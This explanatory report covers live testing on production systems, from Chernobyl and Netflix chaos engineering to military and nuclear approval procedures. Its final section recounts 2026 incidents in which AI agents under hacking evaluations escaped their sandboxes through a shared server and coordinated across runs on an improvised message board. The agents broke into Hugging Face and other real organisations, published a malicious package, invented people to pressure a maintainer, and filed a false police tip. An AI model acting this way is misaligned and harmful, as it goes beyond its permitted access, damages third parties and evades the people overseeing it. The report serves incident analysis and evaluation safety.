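Chernobyl is weaker evidence against testing on production plant than it appears, because the reactor was also dangerous in ordinary service. The commission said that an automatic power reduction could have brought it to a similar state within about an hour, without any experiment. Shutting it down in that state might have had the same result.

But the test did bring the reactor to that state on 26 April, and the timing made matters worse. GRS points out that such a test normally belongs to the period before a plant enters service. Unit 4 had entered service without it. With fresh fuel, the test would have been fairly safe, because extra steam would have weakened the reaction. By April 1986 most of the fuel had been in the core since the beginning, and extra steam strengthened the reaction instead. The engineers needed a real turbine and real pumps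 for the test, but nothing about it required partly used fuel.

The commission thought the accident might not have happened at the planned 700 megawatts, though nobody had yet done the calculations. If so, a fixed minimum starting power would have prevented it that night. Keeping the shutdown system switched on was not enough, because the operators had unknowingly put the reactor in a condition where the system did harm. A way of returning the system to safety has to work from every state the test might reach, including when the test goes wrong.

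### A test launch during the Cuban missile crisis

A live test can also become dangerous when the operation around it changes. On 26 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the US military launched an unarmed missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California on a routine test flight. According to Inkstick's *How Vandenberg became a one stop shop for peace activists*, the military had fitted nuclear warheads to nine missiles at the base days before.

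The political scientist Scott Sagan uncovered the episode in *The Limits of Safety*. He writes, in a passage quoted by the blog Arms Control Wonk (2010), that the Air Force had scheduled the launch before the alert. It kept the test equipment on this one missile while crews fitted warheads to the missiles around it. A Soviet observer who knew about the warheads but not about the test could have mistaken the launch for the start of an attack.

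The flight might have been harmless a month earlier. A live test should therefore need new approval whenever the surrounding operation changes. The nine-hour delay at Chernobyl would have been a good reason to review the plan.

### Faults that software firms cause on purpose

Netflix deliberately breaks parts of its video-streaming service while customers are using it, a practice its engineers call *chaos engineering*. One of their programs, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly chosen servers during working hours, so that programmers have to write software that keeps working when a server fails.

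*Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) argues that a test copy could not replace experiments on the live system. Netflix's system is too large to reproduce in full, and simulated customers do not behave quite like real ones. Some faults also appear only when programs interact. For instance, one program may return a temporary error, which another stores and keeps sending to everyone who makes the same request.

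The engineers run a controlled experiment. They choose a measure of normal service, usually the number of people who start a video each second, and predict that a particular fault will not change it. They then cause the fault for one group of users and compare that group with another that has no fault.

*Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a service that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. If it fails, people should still be able to watch, though they may have to find their place again. To check this, the platform randomly picks 1% of users to receive the fault and another 1% for comparison. It sends each group to its own small set of servers and labels the first group's requests so that only those fail.

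Netflix runs experiments only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., when engineers are at work to respond. Experiments running at the same time may together affect no more than 5% of the traffic in any of its three regions. No experiment may run while engineers are moving users away from a region in trouble. In October 1962, the Air Force either had no equivalent of this last rule or did not apply it.

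The platform also stops an experiment automatically if too many people can't start a video. Netflix's ordinary monitoring data lagged by about five minutes, which was too slow, so the engineers built a separate count that updates every second.

Basiri, Behnam and colleagues listed four principles, and *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) later added a fifth, controlling the "blast radius", or how badly an experiment affects users. A review of the field, *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), found that several authors have reservations about experiments on the live service, while others accept them only if engineers can control the fault.

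### Gradual release

Software firms use a similar method, called a *canary* release, to introduce a new version of a program. They give it to a small share of users, compare its results with the old version's, and extend it in steps if they find no difference. If the new version fails, the firm returns those users to the old one. The name comes from the birds that miners once carried to detect gas.

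Both methods can fail to detect a serious fault if it affects only a small group of viewers. Suppose a new version fails completely on one brand of television, which 0.5% of viewers own. The number of videos started falls by only 0.5%, which is easy to miss among ordinary fluctuations. Netflix's engineers could include more owners of that brand, but have been reluctant to because any fault would then affect more of those owners.

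Rare faults are even harder to find. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 and the firm tries the new version on 10,000 people, there is about a 90% chance that none of them will encounter it. About ten people would encounter it after a full release to a million users.

Counting errors instead of successes helps with small groups but creates false alarms, because a single broken device can report the same error over and over. For this reason, Netflix had to substantially raise the error threshold for its automatic stop. A higher threshold reduces needless stops but lets some real faults last longer.

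A test also covers only the fault that the engineers chose. In one Netflix experiment, the system coped well when a service returned errors. In a later incident, all of that service's servers disappeared from the directory that other programs use to find them, a fault the experiment had not simulated.

### How much harm a small test avoids

Suppose a service has a million users. An experiment that breaks it for 1% of them for five minutes causes 50,000 user-minutes of downtime (10,000 × 5). If the same fault later affected everyone for an hour, it would cause 60 million (1,000,000 × 60), or 1,200 times as much. The experiments would therefore prevent as much downtime as they caused if one in every 1,200 prevented such an outage.

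This calculation holds only if the fault stays within the 1% and the automatic stop works. If each experiment also had a 1 in 1,200 chance of causing the full outage, its expected loss would double to 100,000 user-minutes, and one experiment in 600 would have to prevent an outage to offset that loss. Netflix's engineers report that their experiments found wrongly set time limits and services that mattered more than their owners had thought. They do not report how many outages the experiments prevented or caused, so outsiders can't check whether the experiments were worthwhile.

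User-minutes are also a poor measure when some interruptions do more harm than others. Five minutes without an emergency phone line could kill someone, but for each user it counts the same as a five-minute interruption to a film, which is only a nuisance.

### When a live test is defensible

Deliberately causing faults in a live service is defensible when the harm is small, reversible, quickly noticed and confined to people who accept it. Netflix's bookmark experiment meets the first three conditions fairly well. A viewer loses their place in a film, the service returns when the experiment ends, and the engineers see within seconds if people can't start a video.

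The Chernobyl test met none of these conditions. Nobody could confine the fault to 1% of the core, because a surge in one part spread to the rest. The operators could not see how few control rods remained, and the damage was permanent. The people of Pripyat had not agreed to the experiment.

Acceptance is the hardest condition to judge, even for Netflix. Netflix chooses the users for its experiments at random, so they have not volunteered. The company can reasonably argue that customers expect occasional faults and that the experiments reduce the total number of faults. That argument weakens as the possible harm grows. An online pharmacy could not use it to justify switching off its warnings about dangerous drug combinations for 1% of customers, even for five minutes. Some of them might take the wrong medicine, and the pharmacy might not find out for days.

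AI developers will have to apply the same conditions if they test safeguards on the service their users depend on. Permission from the users would not cover everyone at risk, because a test might harm someone who has never used the service, such as the owner of a computer that a user attacks with the model's help.

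## Deciding who approves, runs and stops the experiment

People who want a test's result are badly placed to judge whether its possible harm is small enough to accept. Organisations that run hazardous tests therefore divide responsibility for proposing the experiment, reviewing it independently, controlling the area, stopping the test and paying for the protections that experiments and production share.

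The choices of who approves, runs and stops an experiment affect one another. A reviewer paid from the experiment's budget isn't really independent, and a safety officer may hesitate to stop an experiment if its leader decides whether she is promoted.

### How the US Air Force approves a test flight

The Air Force Test Center (2022), which tests aircraft and weapons for the US Air Force, has one group plan a test, another review it and a senior officer approve it. The procedure has six main steps:

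1. The test team writes a safety plan. It covers the hazards that the test adds to ordinary flying, the causes of each, the measures that should prevent it and what the crew will do if it happens anyway. The team also proposes a risk level of negligible, low, medium or high.
2. A safety review board examines the plan. Its members include a chair, an engineer and someone with experience of running similar tests. None of them may have finances, professional standing or a reputation that depends directly on the test.
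3. The board accepts or changes the risk level. If the members can't agree, the chair decides and records the disagreement, and the dissenters should send their own comments to the approving officer.
4. A squadron commander approves low-risk tests, a group commander approves medium-risk ones, and the head of the whole center approves high-risk ones. The officer has to sign, because silence does not count as approval.
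5. The crew works from approved step-by-step cards. Before each flight, the team goes over the hazards and the conditions for going ahead.
6. If something unexpected happens, such as damage or a result far from the prediction, the team puts the test on hold and calls an independent safety officer. Only the approving officer or someone more senior can restart a test suspended for safety.

The center discourages the approving officer from attending the board's meeting, since the officer's presence might influence the members or undermine the chair. The chair must not report to the organisation running the test, and must be able to speak directly to the commander.

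The approving officer is less independent than the board, because the officer belongs to the chain of command of the unit running the test. The board can recommend against a test but can't forbid it. One argument for this arrangement is that someone has to weigh the danger against the value of the result and answer for the decision. But the officer who decides may also be under pressure to finish the programme.

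Which officer approves a test depends on a rough estimate of its risk. If a test has a 1 in 200 chance of destroying a crewed aircraft, the risk is high and the decision goes to the head of the center. At 1 in 2,000, the risk is medium and a group commander can approve it. The center acknowledges that these probabilities are hard to calculate with confidence for new systems. An optimistic guess could therefore move the decision to a more junior officer, which is a good reason not to let the test team set its own risk level.

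The head of the center can also delegate approval of high-risk tests to the commander of a test wing. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists a 2024 memorandum delegating this authority.

Reviewers should come from outside the unit running the test, especially if the risk is medium or high, but the center lets them come from inside it. The U.S. Air Force lists this permission among the major changes in a local supplement to the rules. An insider may know the aircraft better but must keep working with the people whose plan is under review. If a board with insiders rates the risk higher than the team did, the chair must consider whether different reviewers should look at it. The center has no matching rule for a board that agrees with the team, although loyalty to colleagues is more likely to make a rating too low than too high.

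The authority in charge of a test range may require its own review even if another wing has already approved the test. When several organisations take part, the safety plan also has to name who would investigate an accident. The center prefers them to agree on this in writing beforehand, since after an accident some of them may have a reason to hide information.

### Readiness reviews at US nuclear sites

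A safety plan may require an operator to close a valve within ten seconds, but only a drill shows whether the operator can reach it in time. The US Department of Energy therefore checks the actual staff and equipment before it lets certain nuclear facilities start or restart.

The Department of Energy's current rules, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2* (2026), cover the two categories of facility with the most serious potential accidents. The previous rules, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024), also covered a third, less hazardous category.

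The contractor that runs the site should notify the department at least 90 days before the review and send a plan for it. The review team normally spends a week reading documents, a week interviewing staff and watching them work, and a week writing its report. Members who disagree can put their views in a minority section. The contractor has to resolve some of the team's findings before the facility starts, but needs only an approved plan for correcting the others. An official then authorises the start in writing.

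The leader of a review can't assess work they are directly responsible for. The same rule applies to every member of a contractor's team, but the department's own teams have to follow it only as far as possible. For some facilities, the contractor carries out the review itself and one of its senior officials approves the start. This gives the department weaker protection against a biased decision, though the department still has to agree to the review plan.

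An experiment may need both kinds of review. A board like the Air Force's can reject a bad plan before anyone spends money on it, and a readiness review can reveal that the preparations required by a sound plan haven't been made.

### Stopping, restarting and paying

In the Air Force procedure, it is easier to stop a test than to restart it. This makes sense because an unnecessary stop may waste a day, whereas an unnecessary restart may destroy an aircraft. The center allows unrelated parts of the test to continue only if the test team and the independent safety officer both agree.

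Authority to stop an experiment does little good if the person holding it can't reach the controls or doesn't know how to leave the equipment safe. At Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button caused the reactor's power to surge. The plan therefore has to define "stop" for each stage, for example as closing a feed valve while keeping the cooling on. AI developers have to settle similar details in their escalation rules, particularly for evaluations that run overnight.

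Shared protections can also fall into disrepair while their users argue over who should pay, as the drains at Pirbright did. Researchers who have to pay for every extra protection have a reason to play down the hazard, while production managers who have to pay may see repairs as a subsidy for somebody else's work. One solution is for the site owner to keep a repair fund, with each side contributing according to the hazard it adds. If a repair is overdue, both sides stop any work that depends on it, which gives them a reason to settle the argument quickly.

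### Whether more safeguards prevent accidents

Researchers disagree about how much good organisation can do to prevent accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators can't easily see, and one event leads to the next so quickly that there is little time to intervene. Adding a safeguard does not rule out an accident, because the safeguard is another part that can fail or interact with the rest.

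The solvent company's valve is a small example. It cuts off the trial's cooling water if pressure falls, even though the trial may be overheating at that moment.

Perrow also thought that such systems place conflicting demands on management. Operators need freedom to deal with surprises, but a fast-moving process requires central control and rehearsed responses. He doubted that one organisation could provide both.

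Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, of the University of California, Berkeley, and their colleagues studied why some organisations doing dangerous work, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, seemed to have few serious accidents. They pointed to constant training and to redundancy, such as several people watching the same landing. On a carrier's deck, even the most junior sailor can halt flight operations without asking a superior. The organisational psychologist Karl Weick later stressed deference to expertise, meaning that in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem makes the decision, regardless of rank.

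Both theories are hard to test. Perrow's does not predict when an accident will happen, so a long safe period does not refute it. The reliability researchers chose organisations with good records, so it is hard to tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Their findings may also apply less well to experiments. A carrier's crew practises the same landing thousands of times, but an experiment usually involves something the staff have not done before.

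In *The Limits of Safety*, Sagan compared the two theories using the history of US nuclear weapons, and his conclusion was closer to Perrow's. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he said the military had been less successful at avoiding accidents than people knew, but more successful than anyone should have expected.

He later turned to redundancy itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the facilities less secure, for three reasons:

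- **Common-mode error:** an added guard can defeat the others' work, for instance by secretly helping the attackers.
- **Social shirking:** each guard may take less care because someone else is also watching.
- **Overcompensation:** managers who feel better protected may take bigger risks.

Two reviewers can find fewer faults than one if each is less careful because the other is also checking. Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 80% of the serious faults in a plan. Two equally careful and independent reviewers would together find 96% (1 − 0.2²). If each became less careful and found only half, together they would find 75%. The second reviewer helps only if each still finds more than about 55%.

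*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one on common-mode error. A simulation can show that the argument is consistent, but not how often real guards behave this way.

In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Matthew Bunn described other ways that adding guards might backfire. For example, guards might stop feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that these effects had occurred at some US nuclear plants. But he thought more guards might still bring a substantial benefit, and that these arguments showed only that a plant should consider the number carefully.

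For the solvent trial, the theories lead to different advice. Perrow's theory would support removing the shared cooling-water connection rather than fitting another valve to manage it. The reliability research would support rehearsing the shutdown and letting any operator begin it. Sagan's argument would support asking what a third signature on the plan adds, and giving the third signatory a task that nobody else has. A company can follow all three, but removing a connection should usually come first because it doesn't depend on anyone staying alert.

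### Research on separate business units

Management researchers have studied a similar problem in firms that develop new products while running an established business. *The Ambidextrous Organization* (O'Reilly and Tushman, 2004) examined 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries, and compared four ways of organising the work.

| Design | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
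|---|---|---|
| Inside the firm's ordinary departments | 7 | About a quarter |
| Cross-functional team, within the firm but outside its management hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit with no support from the firm's management | 4 | None |
| Separate unit under the firm's senior managers ("ambidextrous") | 15 | More than 90% |

The established business also tended to do better under the ambidextrous design. Ordinary departments did equally well when the new product was a direct substitute for an existing one.

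The sample is small, and the firms chose their own designs, so better-run firms may have preferred the ambidextrous one. The projects that changed design offer a slightly fairer comparison. Seven of the eight that moved to an ambidextrous design improved substantially, and two of the three that moved away from it got substantially worse.

In 1995 *USA Today* set up its online service on a different floor with its own staff. Other executives saw the service as a competitor and did little to help. It ran short of cash and began losing talented people. From 2000 the newspaper kept the units apart but had their leaders meet every day.

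*Organizational Designs and Innovation Streams* (Tushman, Smith and colleagues, 2010) also found that ambidextrous designs did best among 22 innovations in 13 business units. This confirmation is limited because several of the researchers had worked on the earlier study.

In *Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity*, Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organisations. They found that separate units helped firms of all sizes balance new and established work, especially in high-technology industries, but that service firms did better without the separation.

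It is less clear whether the balance improves a firm's results. The meta-analysis *Organizational ambidexterity and performance* found that the apparent benefit depended heavily on the setting and the research method, and was larger when studies relied on people's perceptions of performance. *Ambidexterity and innovation*, which draws on 330 studies, disputes that the balance directly affects performance.

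All this research measures innovation and business results, not accidents, so it can't show that a separate unit is safer. Its most useful finding for safety is that separate units need shared senior managers who can allocate resources and settle disputes. Some of the methods it describes would not suit hazardous work. *USA Today* gave its executives a joint bonus for growth, but a similar bonus at a chemical plant would give everyone who might delay a dangerous trial a reason to let it go ahead.

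### Too little separation and too much

When the same managers control both production and the experiment, production pressure can override the needs of the experiment. At Chernobyl, a manager with authority over only the test might have postponed it to another day after the grid controller delayed it. It is a warning sign if the production schedule sets the date of the experiment, or if the person who can stop the experiment also has to meet an output target.

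Too much separation leaves nobody who understands both production and the experiment. In the solvent trial, a production engineer might see the cooling-water valve as a protection, while the research chemist assumes that the water will always flow. Although each could describe their own equipment correctly, neither would notice that closing the valve could overheat the reactor.

The Air Force reduces this problem by having test units lend experienced staff to review one another's projects, though a reviewer may go easy on a colleague who will later review the reviewer's own project. It also prefers to use the same people for the technical and safety reviews, so that they already understand the test.

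### Responsibilities for a sample experiment

The table shows who does what in the solvent company's six-week trial. It applies if the company has moved the pilot reactor to a shed outside the production hall and given it its own vent, but the trial still shares the hall's cooling water.

| Task | Who does it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the trial | The research chemist leading it | Suggests a risk level but does not set it |
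| Review the plan | A safety engineer from another site, a peroxide specialist and an experienced operator from the hall | None has a bonus that depends on the trial or the hall's output |
| Check readiness | The same three people, on site | They watch a full rehearsal, including a loss of cooling water |
| Approve the trial | The site director, who is responsible for research and production | Stays away from the review meeting and signs in writing; if the reviewers object, the chief executive decides |
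| Control the area | The chemist controls the shed, and the shift supervisor controls the hall and the cooling water | Each tells the other before making a change that affects both |
| Run the trial | Two trained operators | They follow the approved steps and stop if a step doesn't work |
| Stop the trial | The safety officer on shift, or anyone else who sees a danger | Nobody needs permission, and the company doesn't punish honest mistakes |
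| Restart the trial | The site director | The safety engineer first reviews the cause of the stop |
| Pay for protections | Research pays for the vent and an emergency water tank; a site fund maintains the shared valve | Work that depends on the valve stops if its inspection is overdue |
| Investigate an accident | Safety staff from another site | The company names them before the trial starts |

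The emergency tank is there because of the conflict over the valve. If the hall's water pressure falls, the valve can cut off the trial's normal supply, and the operators can still use the tank to cool the reactor while they shut it down.

A small company may not have enough people to give each role to a different person. One person can hold several roles, but the chemist should not review the plan, and neither the chemist nor the production manager should authorise a restart. The company also needs a rule for when the site director is away. At the Air Force Test Center, a trained deputy can take over, and if the deputy is also away, the decision passes to the next level up. If the solvent company adopts the same rule, a trial that stops at two in the morning may have to wait for someone senior to authorise the restart.

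## How AI evaluations reached real systems in 2026

On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI's on-call staff to network scanning inside the company's research environment. They traced the activity to an evaluation of hacking ability and let it continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same evaluation broke into Hugging Face.

Between July and October, AI developers and outside evaluators disclosed several cases in which agents under test acted on the systems of people who had no part in the test. OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes through a service that the sandboxes shared. Agents in tests built by a contractor, Irregular, used an internet connection that Irregular's customers believed was off. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately left the internet connection on in its tests.

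### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In OpenAI's case, the evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find weaknesses in software and build working attacks on them. Its sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could get software packages from OpenAI's Artifactory server, which fetched them from the internet. OpenAI reports that many runs shared one login to this server. The server therefore connected the sandboxes to one another as well as to the internet.

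Agents began misusing the server during training, two months before the break-in. On 8 May, one agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through the server, failed, and left a file there. On 12 May, another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it needed. Others found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. The agents didn't have to break into anything, because the shared login let them write to the server.

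| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in the server | An internal team saw the messages and some disallowed internet access at about this time |
| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the server | Staff investigated an alert on 27 June but let the evaluation continue |
| 4 and 5 July | Used the server so heavily that it went down late on 4 July | Staff discovered the takeover on 5 July and took the server offline |
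| 7 July | Started new runs | OpenAI resumed cyber evaluations after blocking the routes it knew about |
| 8 and 9 July | Reached the internet again, through a flaw that OpenAI did not know about | OpenAI's account mentions no alert |
| 11 to 13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research machines | A monitoring alert led staff to investigate |

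OpenAI linked the two incidents on 20 July, when login details its staff had found turned out to match ones stolen from Hugging Face. It told the public the next day.

After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new runs and limited the requests agents could make to the package server, but agents could still reach it. They found another flaw within about two days of the restart. OpenAI removed the server from its research sandboxes only after the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas NORAD had cut the connection to its test computers.

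By the time evaluations resumed, people inside OpenAI had seen the message board twice, in May and in June. The company says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or understand why it mattered.

Stopping the run on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and it had trained while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded the model for similar behaviour. But checking the server more closely that day could have revealed the takeover eight days earlier.

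The agents went to Hugging Face to look for answers to their tasks. They used login details already exposed online and weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems, and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours they went from running commands in one part of the production system to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They also used someone's account at an unnamed storage company and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing firm. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI also offers to the public, played a smaller part.

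Many of the agents were working on tasks that may have had no solution. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in, because agents probably also worked longer on them, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason joined the message board more often.

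The agents crossed three of the four boundaries around an evaluation by reaching the public internet, taking over machines in the research environment and interfering with other evaluations. On 9 July, for example, one agent replaced a trusted test file on the package server with its own version, though OpenAI found no evidence that any other run used it. On 19 July, a different model in a separate run found keys left behind by earlier agents and used them to regain administrator control. OpenAI says that none of this affected its customers' data or how its products worked, so by its account the agents did not cross the fourth boundary, which surrounds deployment systems.

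### A test that was online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. The company began its review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. By the next day it had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three organisations. All six involved tests built by Irregular, which assesses models for several AI developers.

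The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude that everything was simulated and that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test machines online, so Claude could reach the internet without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped expose the mistake sooner.

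In one exercise, the name Irregular had invented for the target company matched a real web address. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* states that the firm normally checks for such matches but missed this one because the site was not widely known. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one and attacked it. It got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

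In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it in the hour or so before the library removed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used login details from that system to get further into the company's network. In the remaining exercise, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

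By 30 July Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data, so only outsiders were at risk.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed. According to SecurityWeek, the model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, tried repeatedly to abandon the exercise once it found it could not reach its target. It could not end the task, and went on to break into outside systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts (records of runs), including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found nothing else as severe.

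Irregular's mistakes were a common-cause failure because it worked for several developers. On 29 July it told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website whose name matched an invented one, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on 4 August. Irregular says a few of its customers were involved in the matching-name case but doesn't identify them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* ties breaches at three AI laboratories to a single supplier. Two developers that use the same contractor may therefore rely on the same unchecked connection.

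Irregular traces the issue to a single scenario, whereas Anthropic says each of its first three incidents came from a different one. Both accounts could be right if Irregular means only the exercise with the matching name.

### Internet access by design

AISI tests leading models to find risks before they reach the public. In late July it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. It had connected the agents to the internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions that went outside the limits of the test and targeted real people and organisations.

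In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left messages and accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. This connected the evaluations through a public website, whatever barriers AISI had put between them on its own machines.

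No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would have made no difference. The instructions listed the networks that agents could attack but did not specify how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task also led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the limits. The mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had the information they needed. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and says it did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

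The evaluation began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI told the public about Hugging Face. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Their monitoring covered AISI's systems in general, and AISI thinks monitoring designed for the evaluation could have caught the problem sooner. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August, six days after the alert.

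AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the attempts failed only because somebody was careful. For instance, one member of the public suspected that a file was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment.

### Misled models or reckless ones

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models, because Claude had apparently believed everything was simulated. By September the company had revised this view, mainly because of Mythos 5. Early in its run, the model wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.

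Anthropic's staff tested this explanation by restarting Mythos 5 from points partway through the run and changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks that its models tended to interpret the evidence in ways that let them continue, and that they were too willing to risk harm to finish a task.

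Opus 4.7 recognised that the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target. It attacked significantly less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model carried on in most reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Irregular draws a milder conclusion. It says the website with the matching name was poorly protected, most leading models could easily have broken in, and the incident shows nothing notable about any one of them. This may be true of their ability, but AISI's results suggest that some models are more likely than others to go beyond a test's limits. Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). The other five models never did in a combined 44 runs. The comparison is rough because some agents built on what an earlier one had left behind.

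Newer models do not always behave better. In one of Anthropic's simulated exercises, which could be solved only by going outside the permitted limits, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. But on 28 September AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models.

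Anthropic still believes that its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. An open connection made harm possible in every run that had one, and the model's behaviour determined which of those runs caused harm.

### A false police tip and 20 visa forms

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further cases, some on US government websites. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the models had exploited basic software flaws, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed limits on access to public data.

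In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched a description. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* dates the tip to 18 July. The model's instructions barred it from creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly bar it from submitting forms. According to the White House, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. If the tip was among them, it went unnoticed for about ten weeks. The police learned of it in the week of the disclosure and called the delay unacceptable.

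The Insider also reported, in the Russian-language article *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, that Anthropic's agents sent the State Department 20 incomplete visa applications, which the department did not consider. OpenAI had earlier reported unexpected activity by its agents on the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

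Anthropic says that its October cases had minimal effects and considers them less severe than some of its earlier ones, but they are still relevant to which tests a developer should isolate. Anthropic told the police that the tip came from an automated testing process, and nothing in the reports suggests that this process was testing hacking. A developer that isolated only its dangerous capability evaluations might therefore have left it connected, and the dangerous job at Tokaimura was similarly classed as production.

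### Causes and detection compared

Only OpenAI's agents had to defeat a barrier to reach the internet. In the other cases, the connection was already open, by mistake or by choice. A stronger sandbox would therefore address only one of the causes.

Faulty or impossible tasks played a part in most of the cases. OpenAI's agents mainly discussed unsolved tasks, and some of AISI's agents concluded that theirs could not be solved within the limits. In three of Anthropic's four incidents, the model turned to outside systems after it had trouble reaching the target inside the exercise. Mistakes in a test can therefore make it more dangerous as well as less informative.

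| Case | Boundary crossed | Cause | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Public internet, other evaluations and research environment | Flaws in a package server that many runs shared | Hugging Face and, separately, OpenAI | 8 days from the start of the intrusion to OpenAI's alert | Hugging Face, and customers of two other online services |
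| Irregular's tests of Anthropic's models | Public internet | A test environment that was online by mistake | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents, and about seven for the January one | Three organisations, and others in January |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI's models | Public internet | The environment was online by mistake, and an invented name matched a real site | Irregular told OpenAI, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular | Not published | The owner of the real website |
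| AISI | Limits on using the internet, and other evaluations | Open access with incomplete instructions | AISI's security staff | 3 days | Nobody, as far as AISI found |
| Anthropic's October disclosure | Limits on using outside websites | For the police tip, instructions that did not rule out forms | Anthropic | About 10 weeks for the police tip | The Philadelphia police and other public bodies, with minimal effects according to Anthropic |

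Incidents were detected fastest where someone was watching network traffic as the tests ran. Reading transcripts afterwards took months, partly because, according to Irregular, an agent in a hacking test is meant to attack things, so its logs look suspicious even when it is behaving as intended. Most of the incidents also began late in a run, often after hundreds of steps.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests or built the models, though outsiders had some access in OpenAI's case. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the research group Redwood. The three state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where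 they note otherwise in the report.

In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts the number of agents on the message board at about 1,200. That count covers 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, so it leaves out the warnings of May and June and the takeover of 19 July. METR has also agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, and AISI intends to have METR review the one at AISI.

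First accounts can also understate the harm. In July, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 had got into a company's database. In September, it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

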